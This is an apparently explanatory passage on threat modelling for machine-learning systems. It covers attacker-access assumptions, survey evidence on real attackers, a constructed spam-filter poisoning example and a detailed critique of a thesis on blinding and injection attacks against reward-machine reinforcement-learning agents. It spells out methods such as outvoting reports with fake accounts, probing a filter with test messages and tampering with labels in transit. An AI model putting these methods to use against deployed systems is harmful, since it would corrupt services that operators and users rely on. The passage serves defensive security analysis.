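For the traffic-light agent, one million decisions at five-second intervals take about 58 days, and the same 0.1 per cent cap covers 83 minutes of that time. The formula also fits this case less well because C is no longer fixed. Once poisoned rewards change the policy, even the data that the attacker never touched are different.

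### Kerckhoffs's principle and secret models

A team could try to defeat these attacks by keeping the model secret, but cryptographers have long distrusted that kind of protection. In 1883, the Dutch linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. An army can quickly replace a stolen key, but a cipher that depends on a secret design stops being secure once the design leaks.

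An attacker seldom needs a model's exact parameters, because inputs that fool a substitute model often fool the original too. Parameters therefore differ from a key, even though an owner can hide and replace both. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that train several substitute models without querying the target.

Retraining a model after its parameters leak may not stop an attack developed against the old ones, because different models trained for the same task often learn overlapping decision boundaries. Researchers have found single perturbations that mislead several architectures.

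Parts of a supposedly secret model are often public. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 48.1 per cent further trained a third party's model on their own data, and 88.8 per cent used open-source code.

Secrecy does make an attack harder. Hiding the malware filter's weights turned an attack that needed no queries into one that needed about 600, enough to learn the signs that bring the score down from 3 to zero. But if the owner then allows only 100 queries, the added protection comes from the query limit, which an attacker with a good substitute model could also avoid. An assumption justifies ruling out a route only if it denies the attacker something the route requires, and most evasion routes do not require the exact parameters.

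### Why attack papers and defence papers assume different attackers

Suppose one attacker can only send queries, while a second also has the model's parameters. The second can do anything the first can, so an attack that works for the first works for both, and a defence that stops the second stops both. Researchers can therefore strengthen an attack paper by assuming a weak attacker, and a defence paper by showing that the defence withstands a powerful one.

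Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is worst-case testing, and the history of published defences supports this. Researchers often tested their defences against fairly weak attackers, and others later broke those defences with stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

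A successful white-box attack shows that a model has a weakness, but not that an outsider could exploit it. A defence that has stopped only black-box attackers offers little assurance against an employee who can copy the parameters.

A defence that stops one attacker can be assumed to stop another only when the first has everything the second has. A white-box attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 knows more than an ordinary fraudster, but the fraudster can crop the image or cover a logo, which changes some pixels far more. A defence against the white-box attacker could therefore fail against the fraudster. Teams should check the allowed changes as well as the label "white-box" before they rely on a defence.

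### Evidence about real attackers

Cropping and covering appear to be closer to what attackers do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to judge web pages.

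In July 2022, this detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, though Vassilev and colleagues put the number at 4,600. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and Apruzzese and colleagues inspected a small subset of the rest by hand. Vassilev and colleagues report that there were 100 adversarial pages and that the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

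This evidence is useful, but it comes from one company and one month. The sample also over-represents attacks that partly worked, because it consists of pages the detector was uncertain about. A phisher who used gradients well enough to make the detector confidently wrong would not appear in it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

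Their other cases concern the effort an attack takes and the system around the model. In a 2021 phishing competition, the winning team evaded the detector with 320 queries but submitted last. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, so query count was a poor measure of effort.

Facebook detects spam in several layers, and the early ones try to block attacks at scale, such as floods of queries. Spammers don't see the result immediately, so they cannot easily learn from each attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues compared this with 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the papers gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

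Simple attacks can do damage. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 12 evasion attacks on phishing detectors. The low-effort, realistic attacks reduced performance by 3 to 10 per cent, although some detectors withstood the most realistic ones.

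*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems, but its evidence for the lack of real cases is older work by Apruzzese and colleagues. The absence of gradient attacks is a poor reason to rule out evasion, because an attacker without gradients can search in other ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), for example, considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best.

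Practitioners' opinions add little to this. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, five of whom had encountered a security vulnerability in a machine-learning project. They report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but they based this on a question about whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem", which does not measure that concern.

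Kakkad and colleagues also gave 15 students two hacking exercises. Twelve solved the first, but nobody solved the second, which was to poison a shop's chatbot within 15 minutes. This suggests that a threat model should specify the attacker's skill and time, but the group was small and came from one university. Kakkad and colleagues warn against generalising from the professionals to the whole industry.

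The survey by Grosse and colleagues is more informative because it asked what access outsiders have. About a third of participants (32.8 per cent) let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, and a quarter gave no access to data, model or outputs. The conditions for white-box evasion existed in 4.1 per cent of cases, against 34.6 per cent once the attacker no longer needed the model itself. Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that participants allowed with the number that published attacks needed:

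| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers | Model-theft papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1 per cent did not answer. Most papers fall in ranges that few participants reported, which is why Grosse and colleagues call research threat models too generous to the attacker. The mismatch is smaller than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where the owner allows more. On these figures, at least 24 per cent of participants allow enough queries for such an attack.

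The gap is wider for poisoning. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data. Only 6.6 per cent of participants said that outsiders could access their training data, and 71.6 per cent said that outsiders could not. But a tenth of those who said outsiders could not took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources, so they were still exposed. Almost half of the participants also used third-party models, in which an attacker could plant a backdoor.

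Grosse and colleagues collected these answers between April and July 2023, mostly from Europe and North America. They recruited participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities, and their margin of error of about 6 per cent does not account for bias from this recruitment method. They also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the figures are a weak guide to systems built on language models. Participants could report only the access they knew about, and attackers may have had more.

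## Ruling out attack routes by assumption

Some practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey reported no outside access even though they trained mostly on public data, so they had ruled out a route that attackers could still use. An analyst can avoid this mistake by working out what each route requires and comparing that with everything the attacker could have.

### The exclusion rule

Let Q(r) be the set of things that attack route r requires, and A the set of things the analyst assumes the attacker has. The route is open when A includes everything in Q(r), written Q(r) ⊆ A. It is excluded when A lacks at least one item in Q(r), such as access, knowledge, skill, time or money.

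Granting the attacker more access never closes a route, because the attacker keeps everything they already had. An analyst who is unsure whether an attacker can read the training data can therefore assume they can and see which extra routes open. If none do, the analyst doesn't need to find out. This works only if every requirement is phrased as something the attacker has. For example, the requirement "the operator suspects nothing" should become something like "a way to send 500 reports without setting off an alarm".

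A goal is excluded only if every route to it is closed. Suppose three routes lead to a goal, and they require {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}. An attacker without b cannot use the first two, but can still reach the goal with d alone. On an attack tree, excluding a goal at an OR node means cutting every branch below it. The rule covers only the routes the analyst listed, so the goal may still be reachable by a route nobody thought of.

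Before applying the rule, the analyst has to add to A whatever the attacker could obtain with what they already have. For example, someone who has a colleague's password also has access to everything it unlocks.

### A constructed example: the nightly spam filter

A hypothetical spam filter scores each incoming message during the day and moves high-scoring messages to the spam folder. Users can report any message they receive as "spam" or "not spam". At night, a program labels each reported message by majority vote and retrains the model on the labelled messages. The attacker sells counterfeit watches and wants the advertisements to reach people's inboxes.

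The system has five targets: the reports, the labels, the model file, the incoming messages and the scores. An attacker might read, add to or alter each target, either by day while the filter is in use or at night while it retrains. That gives 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 cells to consider. The team makes five assumptions about the sender and strikes out the cells that each one excludes:

| Assumption about the sender | Cells struck | Cells left |
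|---|---|---|
| Has no access during training | All 15 night-time cells | 15 |
| Cannot reach the label table or the model file | 6 | 9 |
| Cannot see or change scores | 3 | 6 |
| Is not a user, so cannot see, make or change reports | 3 | 3 |
| Cannot read or alter other people's mail | 2 | 1 |

The remaining cell is adding an incoming message during the day, which anyone can do by sending an e-mail. The team has ruled out 29 of the 30 cells but not the sender's goal, because a carefully worded advertisement might still get a low score.

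The sender now opens a free account, which makes the fourth assumption false. Suppose twelve recipients report an advertisement as spam. With thirteen accounts, the sender can outvote them, and that night's training teaches the filter to treat the advertisement as legitimate. The sender has influenced training without logging in to the training computers, so "no training access" still sounds true. The sender can also send test messages to an account and tell from the folder each one lands in roughly whether its score was high or low.

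Registering has therefore opened three more cells: adding reports by day, reading scores by day (in part), and adding labels at night through the nightly program. Each had been ruled out by a different assumption.

Even an unregistered sender has some influence over training, because the text of an advertisement enters the training data when recipients report it, although the recipients choose the label. A sender who filled advertisements with ordinary business vocabulary could train the filter to block ordinary business mail.

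The team's mistake was judging training access by who could log in to the training computers. If they had traced each training example back to the person who supplied it, they would have found the users and the senders. They could then replace "no training access" with a narrower assumption, such as "nobody controls more than ten accounts that are over a month old". The operator could count only the reports from older accounts and look for groups of accounts that vote together.

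### Trust assumptions

Tracing everything back to its source could go on indefinitely. The reports come from accounts, the accounts come from a sign-up page, and the page runs on software that someone else wrote. *Using trust assumptions with security requirements* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2005) describes how analysts stop by making trust assumptions. A trust assumption is a decision to accept, without further analysis, that some part of the system or its surroundings has a property that a security requirement depends on.

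In one example, a computer system has to keep running for eight hours after a power cut, so the analyst adds backup generators. An attacker could take over the generators if the manufacturer had deliberately built a backdoor into them. The analyst can either investigate how the manufacturer makes them or assume that it is trustworthy, which leaves the factory out of the analysis.

Analysts often make such assumptions without noticing. Few would include the compiler, the program that turns source code into a working application, in a security analysis, but Ken Thompson showed in his Turing Award lecture that a compiler could secretly insert a trapdoor into the programs it builds. In *Security Requirements Engineering*, Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008) conclude that every security argument contains trust assumptions, including at least the assumption that the parts left out will do no harm.

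In the 2005 paper, Haley and colleagues also distinguish the chance that a weakness exists because the assumption is false from the chance that an attacker can exploit that weakness. For example, if a corrupted compiler tampers only with a login program that the system does not use, the weakness poses no risk to the system.

A case study by Haley and colleagues shows how drawing a system can disprove an assumption. The system was software for customers who pay online using Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), a specification for card payments. Haley and colleagues first assumed that a merchant could not see a customer's account details, because the details were encrypted when they passed through the merchant's system on their way to a payment gateway. They removed this assumption because the specification's diagram of the process showed that the gateway could send the details back to the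 merchant.

They also rejected the assumption that only authorised people would use the customer's computer, since nothing in the design supported it. Adding a passphrase solved part of the problem but introduced a new assumption, that customers would keep it secret. One French bank found that assumption too risky and also required a smartcard.

Other assumptions were harder to replace. The revised design relied on merchants to store account details securely and on their employees not to reveal them, and inspecting every merchant was impractical. Haley and colleagues leave the customer to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and suggest that the assumptions might lead to a debate about whether the product is worth building.

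### Grounds for exclusion

Teams leave routes out for at least six reasons, and each needs different evidence. The examples below come from the invented spam filter.

| Ground | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | An outsider cannot alter the model file | A check of every path to the file, including backups and staff accounts |
| Too costly | Outvoting the real users would take thousands of accounts | The price of the cheapest method, compared with what the attacker could gain |
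| No motive | Nobody would want the filter to block ordinary mail | Evidence about a wide range of possible attackers, including insiders and vandals |
| Covered by a control | The operator ignores reports from new accounts | A test by someone who tries to get round the control |
| Someone else's responsibility | A cloud company protects the stored reports | The company's agreement to do so, and an account of what happens if it fails |
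| Out of scope | The team is studying the filter and not the mail servers | A reason for the limit, and the name of whoever is studying the servers |

Only the first ground always fits the exclusion rule, because it means the attacker lacks something the route requires. High cost fits if the analyst has included a budget in A, and a control fits if it really removes the access. The other three grounds explain why a team does nothing about a route that may be open.

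Lack of motive is weak evidence for ruling out a route, because an attack can do far more damage than the attacker gains from it. Haley and colleagues give the example of Robert Morris, whose Internet Worm caused millions of dollars of damage although he apparently released it as an experiment. They therefore say that a team can generally assess possible harm without considering particular attackers. Motive still helps a team decide which open route to deal with first.

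Controls also depend on assumptions. A company might keep logs so that users cannot deny what they did, but the logs are useful as proof only if they are accurate and nobody can tamper with them. When a team rules out a route because of a control, it should add the control to the diagram and consider how someone could attack it.

A threat remains even when responsibility for it passes to someone else. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, manufacturers write a "cybersecurity goal" for a risk they decide to reduce. They write a "cybersecurity claim" for a risk they share or keep, as Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues explain. The threat stays in the record in both cases.

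W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft by a security group at the web standards organisation, makes a similar distinction. It treats accepting a threat as a response but declaring it out of scope as something else, which working groups should record separately. Its later advice on presentation is inconsistent with this, because it tells groups to "explicitly accept" threats that are out of scope. The separate record is better, since accepting a risk implies that somebody has considered it, whereas a team can put a component out of scope without looking at it.

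W3C also advises groups to ask what threat would arise if each assumption were false. For the spam filter, asking this about the assumption that "the sender is not a user" would have directly revealed the threat of poisoned reports.

### Feasibility ratings

A team can keep a difficult attack route on the list and rate its feasibility instead of ruling it out. ISO/SAE 21434 rates feasibility as high, medium, low or very low. The team can choose a rating by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment that the attack needs. More points mean that the attack takes more effort and is less feasible.

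The team then combines feasibility with the severity of the harm. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce this risk matrix, adapted from the standard:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
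| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard's example is a car's headlamp system. An attacker breaks into the navigation unit over Bluetooth and sends a false signal that switches off the headlamps at night. The attack has medium feasibility, and its impact is severe because the driver could hit a tree, so the risk value is 4.

In a second attack, someone plugs a Bluetooth device into the car's diagnostic port, compromises the driver's smartphone and floods the car's internal network with messages. The headlamps then stay on low beam. The attack has low feasibility and moderate impact, which gives it a value of 2. A team making yes-or-no decisions might have ruled out this route because it needs physical access to the car. The matrix has no zero, so even a very infeasible attack stays on the list.

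Ratings also show how much depends on a particular assumption. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) rates an attack that works without knowledge of the target system at 8 points, which counts as high feasibility. Removing the need for that knowledge lowered the score by 13 points and raised the feasibility rating two bands, from low to high. For an attack with severe impact, the value in the matrix would then rise from 3 to 5. A team that had left the original attack out of its analysis, on the assumption that outsiders did not know the system, would have had no entry to update.

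The ratings are less precise than they look. Marques and colleagues rated the headlamp attacks with their own method, which draws on a public catalogue of attack patterns. They gave the false signal a risk value of 3, while the standard's example gives it 4. Both gave the flooding a 2. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) summarises criticism from within the car industry that the points system produces inconsistent results. Analysts disagree especially about what "window of opportunity" means. Schröder and Breier concluded that a single value cannot express the effort of attacking machine-learning models in automated driving.

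ISO/SAE 21434 also doesn't distinguish the effort of inventing an attack from the effort of repeating it. The scheme for certifying smartcards rates these separately, as *Automotive Hardware Attacks* notes. The difference would be large for the spam filter. Finding a wording that gets through might take hundreds of test messages, but another sender could then copy it without any testing.

A sensible compromise is to rule out a route only when the attacker lacks something it requires, and to rate routes that are merely difficult. The team should also state any threshold it uses. If it acts only on risks rated 3 or more, it has in effect excluded everything below 3, and it should give reasons for those exclusions too.

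### How analysts use assumptions

*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 written assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system, a commercial online service that produces documents such as invoices and payslips and delivers them by e-mail, online banking or post. Ninety-one of the participants were master's students who had already worked on the system in a software architecture course, and five were security experts.

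Everyone received the same data flow diagram and had two and a half hours to analyse it on paper. To save time, they considered only spoofing, tampering, repudiation and information disclosure. They listed their threats and wrote their assumptions on a separate sheet. Two experts independently classified each assumption by its purpose and discussed any disagreements.

| Purpose of the assumption | Students (602 assumptions) | Security experts (38 assumptions) |
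|---|---|---|
| Exclude a threat | 58.3% | 73.7% |
| Explain why a threat applies | 23.9% | 18.4% |
| Set a threat's priority | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| Unclear | 2.0% | 5.3% |

Across both groups, 379 of the 640 assumptions (59 per cent) excluded threats. One participant wrote that encryption keys "are stored safely", which removed every threat that begins with a stolen key. Another ruled out tampering with any of the system's internal data flows because they ran over a local network.

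Only 25 per cent of the students' assumptions and 37 per cent of the experts' stated both a condition and its effect on the threats. A typical entry was "passwords are encrypted", with no mention of which threats this excluded. If the passwords later turned out not to be encrypted, the team would have to work out again which threats to reconsider.

Only about 9 per cent of the assumptions referred to an attacker's abilities or motives, explicitly or implicitly, and only about 12 per cent to trust in an outside party. Many more described security measures that the participant supposed were already in place. Van Landuyt and Joosen partly blame the data flow diagram, which has no symbol for such measures, and recommend that teams describe attackers and trust relationships explicitly.

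Van Landuyt and Joosen also judged 39 of the students' assumptions, or 6.5 per cent, implausible. One was that delivery status reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports reveal who has received and read a document. They counted only clear cases, so the true share of wrong assumptions is probably higher.

The study is good evidence that people use assumptions mainly to shorten their work, at least in an exercise like this one. The time limit may have encouraged exclusions, although Van Landuyt and Joosen point out that industry teams face deadlines too. Only 41 per cent of the students had heard of STRIDE before, and 85 per cent found it difficult to write assumptions. Five experts are too few to compare with the students. An earlier study by the same researchers, *A descriptive study of assumptions made in LINDDUN privacy threat elicitation* (2019), covered privacy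 threats to a smart metering system and had largely similar results.

### Recording an assumption

Shostack's template for recording assumptions has columns for the assumption, "Impact if wrong", "Who to talk to" and "Who's following up". He also advises teams to enter the checks in their bug tracker, so that each assumption has an owner and an open task.

The template does not ask which routes the assumption excludes. Van Landuyt and Joosen want teams to record this link as well. Haley and colleagues' format adds two other useful fields: the conditions that must hold for the assumption to be valid, and the reasons for believing it. A combined record for the spam filter could look like this:

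| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Nobody controls more than ten accounts that are over a month old |
| Excluded routes | Outvoting real users' reports on messages with more than ten "spam" votes |
| Depends on | The sign-up page limits accounts per phone number |
| Reasons for believing it | An audit of 500 accounts found no group larger than four |
| Impact if wrong | The sender can choose labels, and the filter learns to let the advertisements through |
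| Who to talk to | The head of the accounts team |
| Who's following up | The engineer who runs the nightly retraining, every three months |

Writing the record exposes a gap in the exclusion. If a message has only five "spam" votes, six false reports are enough to outvote them, and the assumption allows that many. The operator would have to accept this risk or require more votes before using a message for training.

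### When many assumptions must all hold

A threat model with many exclusions is correct only if all the assumptions behind them are true. If ten independent assumptions each have a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With twenty assumptions, it falls to about 36 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that all ten are true, the team would need to be about 99.5 per cent confident in each.

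These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often assumptions in finished threat models are false. Assumptions are also seldom independent. In an example from Haley and colleagues, the assumption that employees keep their passwords private depends on the assumption that administrators do not reveal one person's password to someone else.

If all ten assumptions depend on the same fact and are true or false together, the chance that all of them are true rises to 95 per cent. If no two can be false at once, it falls to 50 per cent. The average number of false assumptions is 0.5 in every case, but a team with at least one false assumption has about 1.2 on average if the assumptions are independent, and ten if they are true or false together. In the latter case, every route the team excluded opens at the same time.

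The student data suggest that implausible assumptions tend to come from the same people. If the 39 implausible assumptions had been spread at random among the 91 students, about 35 per cent of them would have made at least one, but only 23 students (25 per cent) did. A reviewer who finds one implausible assumption in a threat model therefore has reason to check that person's other assumptions more carefully.

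Dependence has a different effect when two assumptions protect against the same route. Suppose the spam filter's operator encrypts the model file and also restricts who can log in to the computer that holds it. An attacker must get past both measures to alter the model. If each measure has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent. But if one administrator's account provides both the login and the encryption key, someone who steals that account defeats both measures, and the chance that both fail could be as high as 5 per cent.

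## A worked case: an agent guided by a reward machine

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023), a master's thesis from the University of Brescia, names three targets for an attack on a reinforcement-learning agent, rules out two by assumption and attacks the third. Nodari writes out his assumptions, so a reader can check whether each one denies the attacker something the excluded route requires.

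### The cookie and the button

Nodari's introductory example is a small grid with a hallway and two rooms. The agent starts in the hallway and has to eat a cookie in room 1, but the cookie appears only after the agent presses a button in room 2. Eating the cookie gives a reward of +1, pressing the button gives 0, and every other step gives −0.1.

In one version of the task, the agent sees only the room it is in. From the hallway, it cannot tell whether it has already pressed the button. A reward machine supplies this memory. It is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Nodari defines it as R = (U, u₀, T, δᵤ, δᵣ):

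| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| U | States in which the task is still going on | u₀ (no cookie yet) and u₁ (cookie in room 1) |
| u₀ | Start state | No cookie yet |
| T | Terminal states | u₂ (the agent has eaten the cookie) |
| δᵤ | Transition function: takes a state and a label, gives the next state | Pressing the button moves the machine from u₀ to u₁, and eating the cookie moves it from u₁ to u₂ |
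| δᵣ | Reward function: takes a state and a label, gives a number | +1 for eating the cookie |

A label is the set of high-level events that have just occurred. In the example, the possible events are B (the agent has pressed the button) and C (it has eaten the cookie), and the label is empty on most steps. The labelling function L(s, a, s′) produces the label from the situation s before an action, the action a and the situation s′ after it. Each step then runs as follows:

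1. The agent chooses an action from its current observation and the machine's current state.
2. The environment changes, and the labelling function outputs a label.
3. The transition function uses the label to update the machine's state, and the reward function uses it to set the reward.

Nodari trains his agents with Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which learns a separate policy for each machine state. In u₀ the best policy is to go right to the button, and in u₁ it is to go left to the cookie. If the machine moves to u₁ too early, the agent will keep going left towards a cookie that does not exist. Nodari describes the machine as storing the agent's memory and the labelling function as supplying the information in it.

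### Assumptions about the attacker

Nodari wanted to design an attack that would apply to many systems, demand little of the attacker and do serious damage. He chose three assumptions to suit:

- The attacker wants the agent to fail at its task and does not mind how. Almost any operator could have a rival with this goal, whereas few attackers would gain from making an agent take particular actions.
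- The attacker has access only after deployment. Nodari argues that organisations usually train agents in isolated environments behind firewalls.
- The attacker knows as little as possible about the agent's inner workings.

Nodari concedes in a footnote that whether the claim about isolated training is true depends heavily on the organisation. For example, firewalls would not have isolated the energy-trading bots that Patel describes, because the bots' developers relied on public software libraries.

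### From three targets to one

Nodari then divides the reward machine into three targets and applies his assumptions.

| Target | What it covers | Nodari's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The states and the connections between them | Excluded: the developer fixes it before training, and an attacker would need inside knowledge |
| Reward dynamics | The reward function and the labels it receives | Excluded: rewards matter only during training, and an attacker would need inside knowledge |
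| State dynamics | The transition function and the labels it receives | Kept |

The case for excluding the structure is weak, because an attacker can still change a machine that the developer fixed before training. A deployed agent has to store its machine somewhere, perhaps in a file that lists the transitions. An attacker with only deployment-time access could edit that file so that pressing the button no longer moves the machine to u₁, and the agent would go on behaving as if there were no cookie. Nodari himself notes that the structure still affects the agent's behaviour after training.

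Closing this route would require a further assumption, that the attacker cannot write to where the agent stores its reward machine. That may be true of many systems, but someone would have to check the file permissions, backups and software updates.

The targets also overlap. The transition function defines the connections between states, so Nodari counts it as part of the structure, which he excludes. He then lists it as one of the two parts of the state dynamics, which he keeps. He finally picks the labelling function over the transition function because it suits his attack better, without showing that the transition function is out of reach.

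Nodari's other reason for both exclusions is that the attacker lacks inside knowledge. But someone who only wants the agent to fail could delete the machine's file, or overwrite it with random data, without reading it. Inside knowledge matters more for a goal that he set aside, such as steering the agent into a particular room.

An attacker who doesn't know the reward machine might be able to infer it. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, work out what data are sufficient to learn a reward machine without observing its rewards, labels or states. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) presents another way to learn one without observing the rewards or the machine's state. Neither paper describes an attack, and both methods need information about the agent's policy, which an outsider would have to get by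 watching the agent act. But they make it risky to assume that a reward machine will stay secret just because it is unpublished.

Excluding reward dynamics is sound for an agent that no longer learns, since nothing it does after release depends on the reward. Nodari notes in a footnote that he ignores agents that keep learning, for simplicity. An attacker who can change the labels would need no extra access to change such an agent's rewards, because the reward function takes the label as an input. QRM would multiply the damage, because it reuses every step to update the policy for each machine state. In a machine with seven non-terminal states, one false label would produce seven training examples.

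An engineer who copied these exclusions into the record for a real product would leave the stored machine unprotected.

### Getting between the labelling function and the agent

Nodari prefers the labelling function partly because it may be a separate program. In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) describe a small military drone that searches a building for a particular person. When face-recognition software reports that the drone has found him, the drone leaves and signals its base. A developer might run software like this separately from the agent's main program, or even on a server that sends labels over a network.

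The attack needs a position between the two programs, from which the attacker can intercept each label, change it and pass it on. Security engineers call this a man-in-the-middle attack. Nodari classes it as black-box because the attacker need not know how the agent works, although he accepts that this is debatable if the labelling function counts as part of the agent. The demand on access is greater than the demand on knowledge, and it depends on how the developer has built the system:

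| Arrangement | What the attacker needs | Could the same access reach the stored machine? |
|---|---|---|
| One program does both jobs | Control of that program | Yes |
| Two programs on one computer | Control of the connection between them | Possibly |
| A labelling server on a network | Control of the network connection | Not by itself |

Nodari rules out attacks on the reward machine's structure, which makes most sense for the labelling server. If one program both assigns the labels and runs the machine, the attacker he describes could edit the machine, which would be easier than altering labels one by one.

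Some designs have no such position. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) proposes a machine that applies formulas directly to the agent's observations, so the developer does not have to write a labelling function. An attacker would have to change the observations or the machine instead.

### Injecting events and withholding them

An attacker in the middle can add false events or remove true ones. Nodari calls the general case a hallucination attack. At each time step t, the attacker replaces the true label σ with τ(t, σ), which can be any set of events that the system recognises. A blinding attack is the special case in which the attacker only removes events, so the new label must be a subset of the true one:

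τ(t, σ) ⊆ σ

In the example, injecting B before the agent presses the button sends the machine to u₁. Withholding B after the agent presses the button leaves the machine in u₀.

The subset condition greatly reduces the attacker's options. Nodari's full-sized version of the task, Cookie World, has eight events: four for the room the agent is in (0 to 3), two for seeing the button or the cookie (b and c), and two for pressing the button or eating the cookie (B and C). When the agent presses the button in room 3, the label is {3, B}. An injector could replace it with any of the other 255 possible sets, but a withholder could replace it only with {3}, {B} or an empty label.

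Nodari concentrates on withholding events because it requires less knowledge than injecting them. To inject events effectively, an attacker has to know which event will move the machine from its current state and which move will do the most harm. Withholding information that the agent learned to rely on might be enough to make it fail.

He also writes that withholding can only prevent transitions, but his own Cookie World is a counterexample. In his version, the cookie appears at random in room 0 or room 2. When the agent enters room 0, the machine records that the cookie is there if the label is {0, c}, and that it is in room 2 if the label is {0}. An attacker who removes c from {0, c} therefore triggers a false transition, even though the new label is a subset of the true one.

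Injecting and withholding labels also require different defences. If the labelling server signs each message, the agent can reject any label that someone has altered. But the attacker can still block whole messages, and an agent that treats a missing label as an empty one remains vulnerable to withholding. The server would also have to number its messages, and the agent would need a safe response to gaps in the numbering.

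### Random tampering

Nodari tested his attacks on three existing benchmark tasks. All three tasks use the same map, which has three rooms and a hallway. The agent sees only the room it is in, and each action has a 10 per cent chance of a random outcome.

- In Cookie World, the agent presses the button, finds the cookie and eats it.
- In Keys World, it fetches two keys, one at a time, to open two doors and reach a goal.
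- In Symbol World, it reads an instruction in one room and collects the matching symbol from another. Collecting a wrong symbol ends the episode with a reward of −1.

For each task, he trained ten basic agents and ten with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards for progress through the machine. Nobody tampered with the labels during training. He then ran each test for 1,000 episodes per agent, each of at most 500 steps. Without an attack, all the agents he kept succeeded every time.

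Nodari tested only one of the ten basic Keys World agents and discarded the rest, most of which had learned to walk into a wall in the hallway and rely on random actions to move on. Every result for basic agents in Keys World therefore comes from a single agent.

His simplest attack tampers with labels at random. The failure rates when it affected half of all labels were:

| Task | Injecting, basic agents | Withholding, basic agents | Withholding, agents with reward shaping |
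|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 54.8% | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Keys World | 80.9% (one agent) | 59.1% (one agent) | 63.6% |
| Symbol World | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.01% |

The 59.1 per cent for Keys World would be weak evidence by itself, but the ten agents with reward shaping had a similar failure rate. In Symbol World, an agent that misses its instruction can read it again on the next step, so withholding mainly delayed the agent. The average successful episode grew from 18.6 steps to 22.3.

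Injection caused a different kind of failure there. Every basic agent that failed had collected a wrong symbol, and none had run out of time. Nodari and Cerutti explain that one false label when the agent reads its instruction can give it the wrong task, and later correct labels do not fix this. Random tampering seldom happens at that moment, but an attacker could target it. Their paper reports the same data as the thesis for Cookie World and Symbol World, so it does not replicate the results.

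The comparison between injecting and withholding events is also uneven. In Nodari and Cerutti's procedure, injection replaces one event in the label with a random one, or removes it if the two match, whereas random withholding can remove several events at once.

### Choosing what to withhold

Nodari next gave the attacker a strategy. In an event-blinding attack, the attacker first watches the labels without interfering and picks a target label that appears in as many episodes as possible. It breaks ties by choosing labels that appear early, and then rare ones. It then removes the target either every time it appears or only during its first unbroken run.

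An edge-blinding attack instead targets a transition in the machine. The attacker reads the machine's current state and interferes only when a label would trigger that transition.

| Attack | Task | Labels tampered with, basic agents | Failures | Labels tampered with, reward shaping | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one label every time | Cookie | 88.9% | 80.0% | 58.4% | 20.5% |
| | Keys | 100% | 100% (one agent) | 86.1% | 95.2% |
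| | Symbol | 98.9% | 70.1% | 98.3% | 47.4% |
| Block one transition every time | Cookie | 73.4% | 100% | 93.0% | 100% |
| | Keys | 63.9% | 100% (one agent) | 85.9% | 57.3% |
| | Symbol | 73.2% | 11.6% | 76.9% | 11.5% |
| Block one transition during its first run only | Cookie | 2.7% | 0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| | Keys | 0.19% | 66.4% (one agent) | 0.82% | 4.3% |
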